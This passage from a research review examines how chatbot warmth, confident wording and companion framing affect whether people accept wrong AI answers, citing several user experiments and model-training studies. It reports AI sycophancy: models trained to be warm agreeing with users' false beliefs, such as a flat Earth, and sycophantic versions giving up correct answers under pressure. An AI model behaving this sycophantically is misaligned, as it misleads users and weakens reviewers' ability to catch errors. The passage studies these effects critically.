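Yazan and colleagues emphasise that warmth increased agreement with wrong answers, but it increased agreement with right answers almost as much. The estimated effects, in log-odds, were 0.72 for wrong answers and 0.66 for right ones. The effect for right answers narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057), but that doesn't show that warmth affected the two differently. More likely, warmth made people readier to accept any answer, without making them worse at telling right from wrong. The overall effect on agreement wasn't significant either (p = 0.077), so the finding needs repeating.

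When the chatbot was wrong, its warmth had no detectable effect on people's accuracy. This is only partly reassuring, because each question had four options and someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. A reviewer deciding whether to accept a code change only needs to reject a faulty one, so agreement with the chatbot is the more relevant measure.

Warmth didn't detectably change whether people opened websites, consulted another AI or sent the chatbot a message, although the supposed causal chain predicts that they would check a warm chatbot less. Warmth may instead have affected how they weighed the evidence.

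Whether participants checked answers depended mostly on the person. Of the 199, 82 visited an ordinary website for every question and 63 never visited one. Those who trusted chatbots more in general were much less likely to visit a website and more likely to accept wrong answers. This supports the idea that trust reduces checking, but the researchers measured trust after the task and didn't vary it experimentally.

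Visiting more ordinary websites was also not associated with more correct answers. The researchers had chosen the chatbot's wrong answers from common errors in search results, so people who searched could easily find the same mistake. Consulting another AI, however, was associated with higher accuracy.

### Why trust ratings can mislead

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether believing that an AI has a mind makes people rely on it. People watched a five-minute video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video. In both the first study (470 people) and the second (604 people), those who saw the companion video believed more strongly that language models had mental capacities such as intentions and memory.

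In the second study, participants also answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. They agreed with it 76.6% of the time after the companion video and 75.8% after no video, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Using Theta seemed to weaken the video's effect. People who had watched the companion video rated the models' thinking abilities at 5.4 out of 7 if they had already used Theta and 5.8 if they hadn't.

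The contents of Theta's answers mattered far more. People agreed with 85% of consistent answers but only 62% of self-contradictory ones. After the machine video, agreement with the self-contradictory answers fell to 57%. People may have been reading more closely, but half of those answers had reached the right conclusion, so a rejected answer wasn't necessarily wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, which used a similar task, found that providing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased it on right ones. A companion video or a friendly greeting couldn't be expected to do that, because neither helps people identify which answers are wrong.

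The videos were about language models in general, so an AI that itself behaved like a companion might have a stronger effect. The results are still evidence against the idea that seeing a mind in an AI is enough to make people accept its output.

Whether trust changes behaviour is also uncertain. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much to donate after talking to an AI, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They rated the AI advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but donations didn't differ across the three conditions. Since neither kind of adviser changed the donations, the experiment can't show whether trust matters when advice does have an effect. A donation also has no correct amount for a reviewer to check.

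Ratings can even favour the less reliable system. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, two were told to be sycophantic to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. Sycophancy here means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of independent judgement.

When a simulated user repeatedly pressed for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and the most sycophantic version 9%. But when 398 people each used one of the four versions to discuss policy or get help with emails, they found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary version. The version they used didn't significantly affect how often they changed their opinions or how good their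 final emails were.

The accuracy scores came from separate tests, so participants had little chance to see how reliable each version was. But a company that used their ratings to choose an assistant would not pick the version that best withstood pressure.

More personality doesn't always improve ratings, though. *Vibe Check* (Desai and Rahman, 2025) compared three versions of an assistant that differed only in how strongly they expressed a personality. People trusted the medium version more than the most restrained one, and found it more likeable than either of the others. Xiao and colleagues argue that designers can use human-like cues to help people understand a system, and should match those cues to the system's abilities. A consistent style could also help reviewers predict a system's behaviour. If an agent always began its report with what it hadn't tested, for example, a developer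 would learn where to look first, whether or not the agent sounded human.

### Confidence and doubt

Stated confidence, unlike a face or a greeting, can be informative. A doctor who says "I'm not sure" gives the patient a reason to get a second opinion. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that language models can present invented content in the same fluent, confident language as facts, so the reader gets no such warning.

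In Park and colleagues' experiment on flawed reasoning, people reported fewer errors when a few words made the reasoning sound confident rather than hedged.

In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested how an AI's expressions of doubt affected 404 people answering medical questions. When the AI's answer began with words like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and gave more correct answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant. These results don't prove that first-person wording worked better, because the difference between the two effects may not itself be significant, but they do show that first-person wording can accompany better judgement. First-person expressions of confidence, such as "I'm certain", might make judgement worse.

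Participants in that experiment could also search the web. According to Yazan and colleagues, searching reduced blind agreement and improved accuracy, but people with the AI still did worse overall than people without it.

Expressions of doubt help reviewers decide what to check only if they appear more often beside errors. In Ayad and Mitra's collection, more than half of each model's replies contained over five tentative words, such as "maybe" or "perhaps". Tentative wording suits advice about a family quarrel, but it wouldn't help a developer who saw it in most of an agent's reports. A specific doubt, such as whether orders can be placed at exactly midnight, would be more useful because the developer could test it.

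### When warmth changes the work

Yazan and colleagues kept the answers the same and changed only the tone. Training a model to be warm can change the answers themselves.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style without changing their meaning. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on questions with known answers about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

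| What the user's message contained | Increase in errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| The question and a statement of sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11 points |

In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees. Yet the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem.

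Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, to check whether any further training would cause the same losses. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. Asking a model to be warm, without training it, produced similar but smaller and less consistent losses.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that a warm tone explains these declines. They trained three models on the original ChatGPT replies, without changing their tone, and found declines similar to or larger than those from training on warm replies. They attribute the declines to a mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions.

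The two results may be compatible, because a cold rewrite differs from no rewrite. Imitating old ChatGPT replies could make a model less accurate, while concise rewrites could remove some of whatever causes the harm. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations. Their sycophancy test could not have detected much worsening, because the original models already gave sycophantic answers about 95% of the time.

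Shi and colleagues then used training examples closer to the test tasks. Warmth did little harm on most tests, but all three models scored 9 to 23 points lower on a test of whether they contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Models trained to vary their tone with the task did better on that test than the uniformly warm ones. Warmth therefore accounts for some of the lost points, but not all of them.

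Making models less sycophantic without making them cold is also difficult. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. An instruction to prioritise accuracy made all eight less sycophantic, but seven became significantly more likely to be cold or paternalistic when the user deserved support.

The two effects of warmth, more errors and greater acceptance of them, could combine to let more errors past a reviewer. Suppose a system gets 20 answers in 100 wrong and a reader accepts half of those, so 10 errors get through. If warmth training adds 7 errors and the warm tone raises acceptance of errors to two thirds, about 18 get through. This is only an illustration, because the figures come from different models and questions. An experiment that holds the answers fixed would not measure the harm from the added errors.

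### Conditions for distortion

Most of the conditions under which cues might distort review are plausible, but few have direct experimental support.

| Condition | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The tone has nothing to do with the answer's quality | Tested | Warmth increased agreement with wrong answers in Yazan and colleagues' experiment |
| The wording sounds more confident | Tested | People reported fewer errors in Park and colleagues' experiment, though some of the drop may be fewer false alarms |
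| The user is sad or mistaken and the model is trained to be warm | Tested on models, not on reviewers | Ibrahim and colleagues found more errors, but didn't measure whether people caught them |
| The AI has a face | Tested for ratings only | Han and colleagues found small differences in trust and perceived competence |
| The work is hard to verify | Plausible | Yazan and colleagues used only difficult questions, so they couldn't compare the effect of warmth on easy ones |
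| The reviewer is a novice | Plausible | People who knew more about chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong, but the study didn't test whether warmth affected them less |
| The AI has a human-like voice | Plausible | None of these experiments varied it |

Knowing the subject may not protect a reviewer either. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who said they were more familiar with a question's topic were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answer. However, these were self-ratings, not tests of knowledge, and the questions could easily mislead people who half-remembered the answer.
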